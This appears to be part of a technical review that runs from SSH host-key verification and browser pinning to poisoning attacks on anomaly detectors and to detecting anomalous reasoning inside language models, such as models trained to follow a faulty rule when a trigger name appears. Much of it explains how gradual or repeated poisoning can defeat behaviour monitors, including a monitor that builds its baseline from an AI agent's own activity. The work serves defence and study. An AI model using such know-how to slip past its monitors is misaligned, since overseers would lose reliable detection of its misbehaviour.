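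Users saw the warning when GitHub replaced the exposed private key, which removed the danger. If a thief had used that key to intercept connections before 24 March, users would have seen the familiar key and no warning.

In its announcement, GitHub told users to delete the old key and gave the new key and its fingerprint on a web page. Reading that page was an out-of-band check because GitHub's website used separate keys that the exposure hadn't affected. Users who followed the instructions relied on the organisations that vouch for websites instead of on the stored SSH key. Anyone who deleted the old key and accepted the next one without checking it was making an unverified first connection again, and could easily have mistaken an interceptor's key for GitHub's new one because they expected the key to change.

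### Signed DNS records and host certificates

Several fixes are meant to give the client an independent source for the right key, so that nobody has to compare fingerprints by eye, but each requires trusting another party.

The first puts the fingerprint in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that maps names to numerical addresses. The owner of a domain publishes an SSHFP record containing the key type, hash type and fingerprint. The client fetches the record and compares it with the key the server presents. Ordinary DNS answers are easy to forge, so an interceptor could supply a false key and a matching false record. The record is therefore trustworthy only with DNSSEC, an extension that adds digital signatures to DNS. The user must then trust whoever manages the domain's records, as well as the operators above that domain in the directory, who vouch for its signing key. Many clients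 also rely on a separate DNS server to check the signatures, so the network between the client and that server must be secure too.

Few domains publish these records. Neef and Wisiol looked up 136.5 million distinct names and found records for 17,672 of them, or about 1 in 7,700. Most of those names led to a reachable SSH server, and for 10,378 at least one fingerprint matched. But only 3,896 of these used DNSSEC, so clients could not safely rely on the records for the other 6,482. The overall rate somewhat understates adoption, because many domain names have no SSH server that outsiders would use. The missing signatures are harder to excuse, since these owners had already published a fingerprint. OpenSSH has supported the records for nearly 20 years but checks them only if the user turns the feature on.

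Hennig, Neef and Mayer, in *Fix it*, found much the same on German domains and then tried to get the problems fixed. Of 26.5 million names ending in .de, 0.04% had a DNS record of an SSH key fingerprint. Half of those with a reachable SSH server were set up insecurely, mostly because they lacked DNSSEC. In March 2024 the researchers emailed the owners in 518 cases. About five weeks later, owners had fixed the problem in 27% of the 318 cases whose final state the researchers could analyse. Every group in the experiment received an email, so the results don't show how many owners would have fixed the problem without one. Owners corrected wrong fingerprints more often than they added DNSSEC, which may depend on another company. Around 46% of the sites without DNSSEC used a DNS provider that didn't offer it.

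With host certificates, an organisation sets up a certificate authority, a service that signs the public key of each genuine server. The client stores only the authority's public key and accepts any server whose key carries a valid signature. An administrator can reinstall a server and give it a new signed key without causing a warning. This would suit Ylonen's example of 2,000 changes a day.

Certificates reduce the first-contact problem but don't eliminate it, because the client still has to get the authority's key from somewhere. A company can install the key on each laptop before handing it out. The authority also becomes a target, since anyone who can make it sign a false key can impersonate any server to every client that trusts it. Ylonen reports that some financial institutions have used certificates for SSH hosts successfully, while others found the management tools too expensive.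 OpenSSH has its own certificate format, but in 2019 Ylonen had not seen it in wide use, which he attributed mainly to a lack of good tools for issuing and distributing certificates.

### Asking how the server looks from elsewhere

Someone intercepting traffic on a café's wireless network can present a false key to people in the café, but probably not to a computer in another country. In *Perspectives* (2008), Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig built a system that uses this difference. Servers called notaries, in different parts of the Internet, regularly connect to SSH servers and websites and keep a signed history of the keys each one presents. When a client receives an unknown or changed key, it queries several notaries for the keys they have recorded.

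The client accepts the key only if enough notaries agree on it and have agreed for long enough. If the client asks *n* notaries and requires *q* of them to agree, a key has quorum whenever at least *q* report it as the server's key. Its quorum duration is *d* if it has had quorum without interruption for the past *d* units of time. One of the paper's example policies requires three quarters of the notaries to agree and a quorum duration of more than a day. With eight notaries, at least six must have reported the same key at every point during that time.

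The two requirements protect against different attackers. If the attacker controls only the user's local network, the notaries still receive the genuine key, so the false one has no quorum. Blocking the user's messages to the notaries doesn't help the attacker, because then no key has quorum and the client refuses to connect. An attacker close to the server is harder to detect because every notary receives the false key. The history then protects the client only while the attack has lasted less than the required duration.

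An attacker who controls the user's local network and *q* notaries can make a false key look current. Wendlandt and colleagues proposed that other notaries keep copies of each notary's records, to stop the attacker from also inventing a long history for the key. If the client checks *r* copies for each notary, the attacker needs *q* + *qr* machines in the worst case. With *q* = 6 and *r* = 2, that means 18 machines instead of 6. Their released version left out these copies, partly because a single trusted group ran all its notaries.

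The researchers showed that the system was practical. An old server could check 26 keys a second and a modern one 195, or 1.1 million and 8.4 million a day at half capacity. They used a modified SSH client at their university for nearly a year, found the added delay negligible, and called the system invaluable on several occasions, such as a first login over a public wireless network. However, their evidence that it stops attacks comes from analysis on paper, not from tests against real attackers. Ylonen wrote in 2019 that he had never encountered a deployment.

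Perspectives also has a first-use problem, because its notaries began to monitor a server when a client first asked about it. That client could compare the keys seen from several locations but had no history to consult. A legitimate new key also has no history. Under the one-day policy, GitHub's replacement key would have failed the test for its first day, while an attacker with the exposed key would have passed.

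None of these systems can detect that a server has been compromised if it still presents its genuine key. Wendlandt and colleagues state that the client and the server themselves must be completely trusted. If an intruder controls the server, the notaries will all correctly report the same key.

### Why browsers gave up pinning

Websites already had the infrastructure that SSH lacked. A browser accepts a site's key if any of a long list of certificate authorities has signed it. The weakness is that almost any authority on the list can sign a key for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Attackers used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used, so it rejected the certificate even though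 a recognised authority had signed it.

HTTP public key pinning made this protection available to any site. Google engineers wrote the standard, which appeared in 2015, and Chrome and Firefox supported it. A site sent the browser hashes of the keys it would use and an expiry period. The browser stored the hashes and, until they expired, refused to connect unless one of those keys appeared in the site's certificate chain. Except for a few sites whose pins came with the browser, this was trust on first use, because the browser had no pin to check against on the first visit.

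The refusal was much harder to get past than SSH's warning, so a site's mistakes did more harm. Suppose a site pinned its keys for 60 days and then lost them. Someone who had visited the day before the loss would be locked out for the next 59 days. The site could not send a correction, because the browser would refuse the connection before receiving it. The standard therefore required at least one backup key, but a site could lose the backup too, or change to a certificate authority that its pins did not allow.

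An attacker could also cause a lockout on purpose, by taking over a site for an afternoon and pinning keys that only the attacker held. Once the owner recovered the site, the browsers of everyone who had visited that afternoon would reject it, and the attacker could demand money for the keys. An SSH user in this position sees a warning and can delete the bad entry, but most website visitors would not know the entry existed.

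Few sites took the risk. Google announced plans to drop the feature in October 2017, citing low use and these dangers, and removed it from Chrome in 2019. Firefox turned it off in 2020. Chrome kept its built-in pins for Google's own sites, where the company controls both the keys and the browser and can correct a mistake with an update.

Browsers turned instead to public logs of certificates, under a system called Certificate Transparency. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates from publicly trusted authorities to come with signed promises from log operators to list them publicly. A site can change its keys whenever it likes without locking anyone out, but a browser will accept a false certificate that is in the logs until somebody notices it and has it cancelled. Users therefore depend on someone watching the logs, and they must trust the log operators not to hide entries or show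 different versions of a log to different people. The logs are too large to watch by hand. Neef and Wisiol, who used them as a source of domain names, collected roughly 600 million names in 26 days, including many repeats.

SSH has no such log in general use, although Ylonen suggests that something similar might help with the authorities that sign users' keys. The method works for websites because each owner knows which certificates it requested and can recognise one that it did not. The operator of an AI monitor often lacks an independent reference of this kind.

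## Corrupting and cleaning training data, 2006 to 2020

Someone who monitors behaviour without an independent reference has only the training data to go by. It therefore matters how much bad data a detector can learn from before it stops working, and whether anyone can find and remove that data.

In 2006, researchers began to quantify the damage that bad training data can do. Most studied poisoning, in which an adversary chooses every bad observation for maximum effect, rather than accidental contamination. The damage from such an adversary is an upper limit on what the same amount of bad data can do.

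### How far planted data can move an average

In *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006), Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph showed that, for one simple detector, the number of observations an adversary must plant grows exponentially with how far the adversary wants to shift the detector. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019), Joseph, Nelson and colleagues trace the analysis of this detector to that paper and to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis.

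The detector turns each observation into a list of numbers and treats the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. It calculates the mean of its training points and raises an alarm for any new point more than a fixed distance *r* from that mean, so the normal region is a sphere of radius *r*. The detector keeps learning, but only from points it has accepted as normal.

An adversary who wants the detector to accept a harmful action outside the sphere can plant points that pass as normal and pull the mean towards that action. The sphere moves with the mean. The relative displacement *D* is the distance the mean has moved in that direction, divided by the sphere's radius *r*. The adversary plants *i* points, and the detector starts with *n* training points.

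If the detector keeps all its data, a simple argument limits *D*. An accepted point lies at most *r* from the mean, and adding it to *n* others moves the mean by at most *r*/(*n* + 1). The next planted point moves it by at most *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. Adding these up gives

*D* ≤ 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

It follows that the adversary needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the same bound and point out that a tightly fitted sphere is harder to subvert, because displacement is measured in radii. The bound is cautious because it assumes that the adversary knows everything about the detector and supplies every point after the start.

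Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that keeps a fixed window of *n* points and must remove one whenever a new point arrives. In the version that is easiest to analyse, which this section calls averaging, the detector removes the current mean, weighted as one point. The new mean is then (1 − 1/*n*) times the old one plus 1/*n* times the new point. Each planted point can therefore move the mean by up to *r*/*n*, however many came before it, and under the best possible attack *D* = *i*/*n*.

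The table gives the number of planted points for a detector that starts with 1,000.

| Relative displacement *D* | All data kept (at least about) | Fixed window with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data weakens the detector because each new point has the same influence however long the detector runs. Among 1,000 points, one more counts for about 0.1% of the mean. If the detector keeps everything, that share falls to about 0.014% by the time the record reaches 7,000 points, so the mean becomes steadily harder to move. In a fixed window of 1,000 points, the share stays at about 0.1%, and the honest data that held the mean in place drop out.

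Kloft and Laskov found no rule for forgetting that avoided this. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and they argue that removing the oldest is essentially equivalent. They had some hope for removing the point most similar to the new one, since this preserves variety, but in simulations the attack still progressed at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. A larger window slows the attack in proportion to its size.

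A detector that keeps all its data also stops responding to legitimate change. Once it has enough data, its baseline is nearly frozen, and there is no longer a reason for it to keep learning.

How much the exponential bound protects a real system depends on how far the adversary has to move the mean. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of attack on web servers, and all of them lay within 0.18 radii of the edge of the normal region. The two kinds of detector differ very little at that distance (first row of the table). Kloft and Laskov also ran poisoning attacks on a detector that started with 250 real web requests and removed the most similar point each time it added a new one. The number of points the adversary had to replace never exceeded 35% of the original 250.

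### When honest data keep arriving

A web server also receives requests from honest users, so an outside adversary supplies only part of the data. Kloft and Laskov call this share ν. If the detector learns from every honest point, its expected displacement under the averaging rule can never exceed

ν/(1 − ν).

Planted points push the mean outwards with a strength of at most ν, measured in radii. Honest points pull it back with a strength of (1 − ν)*D*, which increases as the mean moves away from them. The mean settles where the two strengths are equal. An adversary with a tenth of the data can therefore shift the mean by only a ninth of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. To reach *D* = 2, the adversary would need two thirds of the data.

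This is a much better guarantee than the exponential one, and Kloft and Laskov checked it on real traffic. They used 2,950 web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and generated the attacks with standard testing software. They calculated that an adversary would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic for poisoning to succeed, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack predicted to need 15.2%, poisoning failed when the adversary had 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

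Fifteen percent of the traffic is a lot on a busy public site, but on a quiet server it might be a few dozen requests. The bound gives no protection if the monitored system produces the whole record, as an AI agent does when a monitor keeps a rolling baseline of that agent alone. If the agent is compromised, the share ν is 100% and the formula gives no upper limit.

The calculation also assumes that the detector keeps learning from every honest point. As the sphere moves, some honest points end up outside it. They cause false alarms, and because the detector learns only from what it accepts, they no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the rate of false alarms. If it rises above a limit α, the detector stops learning for a while and returns to an earlier, safe state. The expected displacement then stays below

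(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

This is the earlier formula with the adversary's share of the data raised from ν to *q* = ν + α(1 − ν), so the bound equals *q*/(1 − *q*). The larger share counts the honest points that the detector wrongly rejects as if the adversary controlled them too. For an adversary with 5% of the data and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. In the web-traffic experiments, a limit of 0.5% was loose enough that small amounts of poisoning did not keep interrupting the detector.

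The remedy depends on the operator knowing which alarms are false and ensuring that the safe state is actually safe. Kloft and Laskov trained their detectors only on harmless requests because, they wrote, the method "assumes clean training data".

These formulas hold for one detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a later work from Purdue University, estimates the smallest number of planted samples that would defeat each of three other common methods and compares these estimates with the numbers needed on standard test data.

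### Poisoning a detector on the Abilene network

An average is easy to analyse, but operators of large networks used more elaborate detectors. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested one on traffic records from Abilene, a 12-hub network that connected American universities. The records gave the volume of traffic every five minutes on 54 links, including those into and out of each hub, or 2,016 measurements per link per week.

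The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for example between day and night, so four patterns were enough to describe ordinary traffic. The detector learned these patterns from one week of data. The following week, it compared the traffic with the closest combination of the four patterns and raised an alarm if the difference was too large.

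In the experiment, an adversary controlled one hub and planned to flood a target with traffic. During the learning week, the adversary sent varying amounts of junk traffic along the route the flood would take. PCA treats whatever varies most as part of the normal pattern, so the junk made large swings on that route look ordinary. Similarly, the bad days in the outbound-call example did harm mainly by inflating the standard deviation.

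With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. This rate doubled when the adversary added junk that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and it rose to 24% when the increase was 10%. These figures are for the more effective of the adversary's two methods, which adjusted the junk to the current traffic at the hub. Setting the detector to learn more than four patterns did not help.

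The adversary did better by adding traffic gradually, an attack Rubinstein and colleagues called "Boiling Frog". The detector relearned what was normal every week, so each small increase made the next look less unusual. Increases of 5% from week to week over three weeks gave the adversary a 50% chance of escaping detection. A follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, also reports that gradual poisoning needs far less junk traffic and only moderately more time.

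The researchers simulated the attacks on recordings of real traffic, so they could not test whether a network engineer would notice an unexplained 10% rise on a few links. They also started with a detector that worked and measured how much worse it became.

### Detectors in industrial plants

Poisoning looked harder where the monitored quantities obey physical laws. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. An attacker might make a sensor show a full tank as nearly empty, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

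The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of recent sensor readings into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on normal operation, it rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. An alarm sounds only if the rebuilding error stays above a threshold for a series of readings, so a single odd value doesn't trigger it. Because equipment ages and conditions change, the operator regularly retrains the network on recent data, leaving out anything that caused an alarm.

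Kravchik and Shabtai assumed an adversary who had full knowledge of the detector and controlled some sensors. The adversary had to change the readings gradually, without triggering an alarm or making the detector treat ordinary operation as suspicious. The controller and the detector received the same false readings, whereas some earlier studies had let the adversary send different readings to each.

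Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms that searched for suitable poisoned data. Both could hide only attacks of certain types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used set of records from a water-treatment test plant, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten attacks relevant to the study. They concluded that neural detectors of this kind are more robust to poisoning than those used for images or malware.

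Ten failures on one plant are good evidence that the task is hard, but they don't rule out a better algorithm. Two years later, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work to two more real-world data sets and a simulated chemical plant. They shifted the emphasis, presenting both algorithms as effective and describing the study as the first demonstration of poisoning against such detectors. They also tested whether poison made for one neural network works on another, and proposed countermeasures.

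The simulated plant made the test more realistic, which can make the adversary's task harder. Recorded data stay the same whatever the adversary does, but a working controller reacts to a false reading by changing something else, and that reaction may expose the poisoned data or weaken their effect. An AI agent's activity has no close equivalent, because no physical law connects the number of files it reads to the number of messages it sends. A monitor therefore has fewer fixed relations to check.

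These plants cannot easily avoid this problem by freezing the baseline. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two data sets recorded at the same test plant at different times. Normal operation had drifted so far between the two recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless.

### Statistics that resist a minority

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, who had poisoned the Abilene detector, also proposed a defence in *Antidote* (2009). They kept the general design but replaced ordinary PCA with a version built on robust statistics, which limit how much a small part of the data can affect the result. When both detectors learned from data poisoned under three different schemes, the original deteriorated badly, while the robust one remained effective and had a significantly lower rate of false alarms.

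In the outbound-call example, with 20% bad learning days, switching to the median lowered the alarm threshold from 39 calls to about 19, so the monitor caught a bad day of 30 calls.

The median in that case is 10.6 calls, only slightly above the true average of 10. Half the days lie within about 1.9 calls of the median, and this distance is called the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.48, which makes it match the standard deviation on clean data, gives about 2.8. Adding three times that to the median gives 19 calls.

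The monitor can also discard every learning day above 19, which removes almost all the bad days and none of the ordinary ones. The mean and standard deviation of the remaining days then give a threshold of about 16, the same as with clean data.

If the agent had made 3,000 calls on each bad day instead of 30, the median and the median absolute deviation would be the same, because only the number of extreme days affects them. This calculation for the same agent shows how both change with the number of bad days.

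| Share of bad learning days | Threshold from mean and standard deviation | Threshold from median and median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 31 | 17 |
| 20% | 39 | 19 |
| 30% | 44 | 22 |
| 40% | 48 | 29 |
| 45% | 49 | 36 |
| 60% | 52 | 45 |
| 80% | 51 | 38 |

The protection fails when about 41% of the days are bad, somewhat before they become a majority. By then the median has moved into the upper part of the ordinary days, and the monitor's range has to extend far below the median to cover half the data, so its estimate of the spread grows.

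When more than half of the learning days are bad, the median falls among the bad days. With 80% contamination, the result is the reverse of the 20% case. The median is 29.4 calls, and a monitor that sets limits on both sides accepts anything from about 21 to 38. It treats misbehaviour as normal and raises an alarm on an honest day with 10 calls. If it discarded unusual learning days, it would discard the honest ones.

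No cleverer formula can repair this, because the arithmetic is the same whichever group is honest.

### Cleaning by vote

Another approach is to find the bad data and remove it before training. Administrators can't do this by hand when the record contains millions of network packets, the small units in which computers send data. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) automated the task by assuming that each attack is concentrated in a short period. For example, a computer worm spreads for a few days until administrators repair the infected machines.

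They cut the training data into slices of a few hours each and trained a small model on each slice. Each model classified every packet as normal or abnormal. A packet's score was the share of models that classified it as abnormal, and some versions gave more weight to models trained on more traffic. If the score exceeded a limit *V*, they removed the packet. They then trained the detector on the remaining packets.

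Suppose an attack is present in a share *p* of the slices. The models trained on those slices accept it and the others reject it, so its score is about 1 − *p*, and the vote removes it if *p* is less than 1 − *V*. With *V* at 0.35, an attack has to be in nearly two thirds of the slices to survive. Lowering *V* makes the cleaning stricter, but it also removes rare legitimate traffic, which will then set off false alarms when it comes back.

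Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, about four million packets. They used 300 hours of the traffic to train 100 small models, 100 hours to build the cleaned detector and 100 hours to test it. The traffic already contained attacks on web forum software. They tried two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which use different methods to learn what byte sequences are usual in a packet.

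| Detector and server | Attack packets detected, before and after cleaning | False alarms, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

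Anagram's detection rates of zero before cleaning are the clearest measurement so far of what contamination does to a detector of this type. Its training data contained the attacks, and it accepted every one of them afterwards. Cleaning the data with a list of known attacks instead of the vote raised detection only to between 17% and 20%.

On the busiest server, a false alarm rate of 0.10% on about 775,000 test packets means roughly 775 false alarms, compared with 99 real attack packets. Cretu and colleagues propose to send every flagged packet to a heavily instrumented copy of the server, which processes it and checks whether it does harm, so that no person has to. They chose *V* to give the best detection on these attacks, and nobody knew what other attacks the traffic might contain. A site using the method for the first time might get worse results.

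Cretu and colleagues then deliberately defeated their own method by putting one attack into every slice and into the data for the final detector. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38% on the three servers. Voting can't remove such an attack, because every model has learned to accept it and its score is zero. Similarly, cutting an agent's history into shorter pieces doesn't help if a habit it has had since its first day appears in all of them.

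Changing the attack each time, as some malicious software does to escape lists of known attacks, hurts the adversary. The researchers planted 20 differently disguised pieces of attack code in each of the 100 slices, and all the small models still flagged another 100 such pieces as abnormal. The models had no constant pattern to learn as normal, so varied behavior is easier to clean out of the training data than repeated behavior.

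To catch an attack that appeared in every slice of the training data, they had each server build a model of the traffic its own vote had rejected and share it with servers at other sites. If one server had learned to accept an attack, the others' models could still flag the same packets as abnormal. In tests where one server was poisoned and the other two were not, the average detection rate rose from about 45–52% to 100%. The faster method of combining the models took less than half a minute but at least roughly doubled the false alarms. The slower method, which reprocessed the training packets, took 11 to 33 minutes and did not increase false alarms.

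This works only if neighbouring sites have seen the attack and rejected it. Cretu and colleagues argue that an adversary would struggle to poison many sites at once, which is reasonable for attacks from outside but less so when the fault comes with the product. The customers who installed the SolarWinds back door all received it in the same update, and copies of one AI model can share a habit from training wherever they run. A site could also do damage by falsely reporting legitimate traffic as abnormal.

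A simpler kind of cleaning removes whatever looks unusual before training begins. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), using programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. The filter caught points designed to do the most damage, which looked quite different from genuine ones. A cruder attack, which gives examples the wrong label, did less harm to an unprotected program but was much harder to filter out, so it did more harm than the first attack once the filter was in place. Unplanned misbehaviour probably resembles the mislabelled examples, since nothing has pushed it towards extreme values.

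### If the first data are already bad

Most of this research starts with a working detector and then corrupts it. Kloft and Laskov measure *D* from a mean computed from honest data. The Abilene experiments compare poisoned weeks with a clean one, and Kravchik and Shabtai add poison to a network that has already learned normal operation. Cretu and colleagues are the main exception. Their traffic contained attacks from the start, though most of the slices had none. A monitor that begins with a compromised system has no clean mean from which to measure *D*, and the bounds do not limit how wrong its starting point is.

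Some of the advice reverses when the early data is bad, because the long memory that protects a clean start also prolongs the effect of a compromised one. Suppose the first 1,000 observations all come from a compromised system, which someone then repairs without notifying the monitor. A detector that keeps all its data and learns from every observation needs 9,000 observations from the repaired system before the bad ones count for only a tenth of the mean. With a fixed window and averaging, it needs about 2,300.

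Learning only from accepted points slows down a poisoner, who has to stay inside the sphere. But it can make things even worse if the sphere was learned from a compromised system and honest behaviour lies outside it. The detector then flags every honest observation and does not learn from it, so the mean never moves back.

Barreno and colleagues suggested a check in 2006 that does not require clean training data. After training, the operator runs the detector on a special test set of known intrusions and variations. If the detector accepts unexpectedly many, something may have corrupted its training. They described their ideas for defences as speculative and did not test this one. Somebody must also collect the intrusions beforehand, and a detector can pass and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that the test set omits.

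## Reference sets for detecting anomalies inside language models, 2022 to 2026

Most detectors in the previous section had to learn from whatever traffic or sensor readings arrived. A developer who monitors a language model can choose the prompts, and can also record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, which may differ even when two answers look the same. Since 2022, researchers have tried to build detectors that use both advantages. They collect a trusted reference set of examples they believe to be free of the behaviour they want to find. They then record how the model processes those examples and flag later answers that it seems to produce differently.

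### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed looking for anomalies inside a model in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model has worked out but does not report. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The cameras may show a diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has replaced it with a fake between two frames. The images are identical, so nobody can tell the cases apart from the predictions alone. But the model may reach those predictions differently, by representing a diamond that stays in place in one case and a theft and replacement in the other.

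Mechanistic anomaly detection uses examples without tampering to find an explanation for how a model normally arrives at a prediction, then tests whether that explanation covers a new case. People don't have to understand the explanation, as long as software can detect when it stops applying.

ARC suggested a cautious rule to handle the few bad cases that might slip into the trusted set. The developer chooses a small share ε, larger than the share of trusted predictions that have a bad cause. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted predictions might then be the complete set of good causes, so the detector flags a new prediction if even one such set fails to explain it.

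Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted set because nobody tried to steal it (70% of cases), because a lock stopped the thief (29.5%) or because of tampering (0.5%). With ε at 1%, an acceptable set of causes must explain at least 99% of cases, and the first two explain 99.5%. They don't explain a new case of tampering, so the detector flags it. If tampering had caused 5% of the trusted cases, the other causes would explain only 95%. Every acceptable set would then have to include tampering, and the detector would accept it. Raising ε to 6% would fix this, but the detector would also flag any legitimate cause behind less than 6% of cases. The developer therefore has to know roughly how contaminated the trusted set might be.

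ARC also expected false alarms about good behaviour. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the detector may flag the first clever defence against one just as it would flag tampering. The plan also needs software that can find and separate causes inside a model. ARC wrote in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, so experimenters have used simpler statistics instead.

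### Distance between activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a medium-sized model produces about 4,000 activations per layer for each piece of text. Researchers usually use an unusual combination of activations as a proxy for "a different reason."

The detector first calculates the mean of each activation over the trusted set. It also calculates the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how closely each pair rises and falls together. For a new example with activations *x*, the Mahalanobis distance is

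√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)),

where μ is the list of means and Σ is the covariance matrix. It measures how far the example lies from the mean, relative to how much the trusted examples vary in that direction.

In a hypothetical model with only two activations, both average 5 over the trusted examples, with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. If a new example exceeds the two means by *a* and *b*, the squared distance is (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²)/0.36. An example with activations of 7 and 7 has a squared distance of 1.6/0.36, or 4.4, and a distance of 2.1. An example with 7 and 3 has a squared distance of 14.4/0.36, or 40, and a distance of 6.3. Each activation is two standard deviations from its mean in both examples, but the second distance is larger because the trusted examples rarely combine a high value with a low one.

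### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which they knew when a model was using bad reasoning. They trained models to answer two-choice questions correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and by a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rules, for example, a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high, and a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They trained eight original models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

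The trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter. The detector had to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter of questions. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of probes, which are small classifiers that estimate the correct answer from each layer's activations.

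They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best versions of their detector averaged 0.95.

AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but can overstate how useful they are in practice. If the scores of normal and anomalous examples follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about half of the anomalies when its threshold allows false alarms on 1% of normal examples. Mallen and colleagues also warned that a threshold may be hard to choose if the trusted examples are easy and the later ones are hard.

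Every trusted prompt in that test contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging prompts without that name, whatever the model did with the question. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set used four of the names that called for correct answers, with questions from the easiest quarter. The test set used twelve other names of each kind, with different questions from the hardest quarter. With one common detector on the model Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except one kind of arithmetic.

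### Results by task

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, they fitted the detector on the trusted set alone. In the offline setting, they also gave it the test examples, without revealing which were anomalous. The best offline detector averaged 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.936 on Mistral 7B. The best online averages were 0.762 and 0.852.

The best offline detector rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test examples vary much more. This works well if many test examples are anomalous in the same way, as they were here, but a kind of misbehaviour that occurred once in ten thousand answers would add almost nothing to the test examples' variation.

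Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. The online figures in this table come from the local outlier factor, which checks whether an example lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours in the trusted set.

| Task | Llama, offline | Llama, online | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
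| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Does a city have over 30,000 people? | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Science questions | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence about the detectors. Llama never properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was little to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, and they list Llama's science and hemisphere questions among them. But the results in their appendix average 0.791 only if both are included, and 0.862 if they are left out.

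The online detector's close-to-chance scores on the population and review questions are harder to dismiss, because Llama did learn the faulty rule for both. Running several detectors together may not help much, because most activation-based detectors drew the same distinctions. Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

The science questions show that an unrepresentative trusted set can cause problems even when it is clean. The correct answer was "yes" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "no" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted on the easy questions therefore had almost no examples of a correct "no" to learn from. Johnston and colleagues did not intend such an extreme shift, but a developer who can verify only easy cases may produce a milder one without noticing.

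The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they differ. The best Llama detector scored 0.806 when the answers match and 0.766 when they differ. This fits Christiano's aim, because the detector responds to something other than the answer. It also means an alarm is not evidence of a wrong answer.

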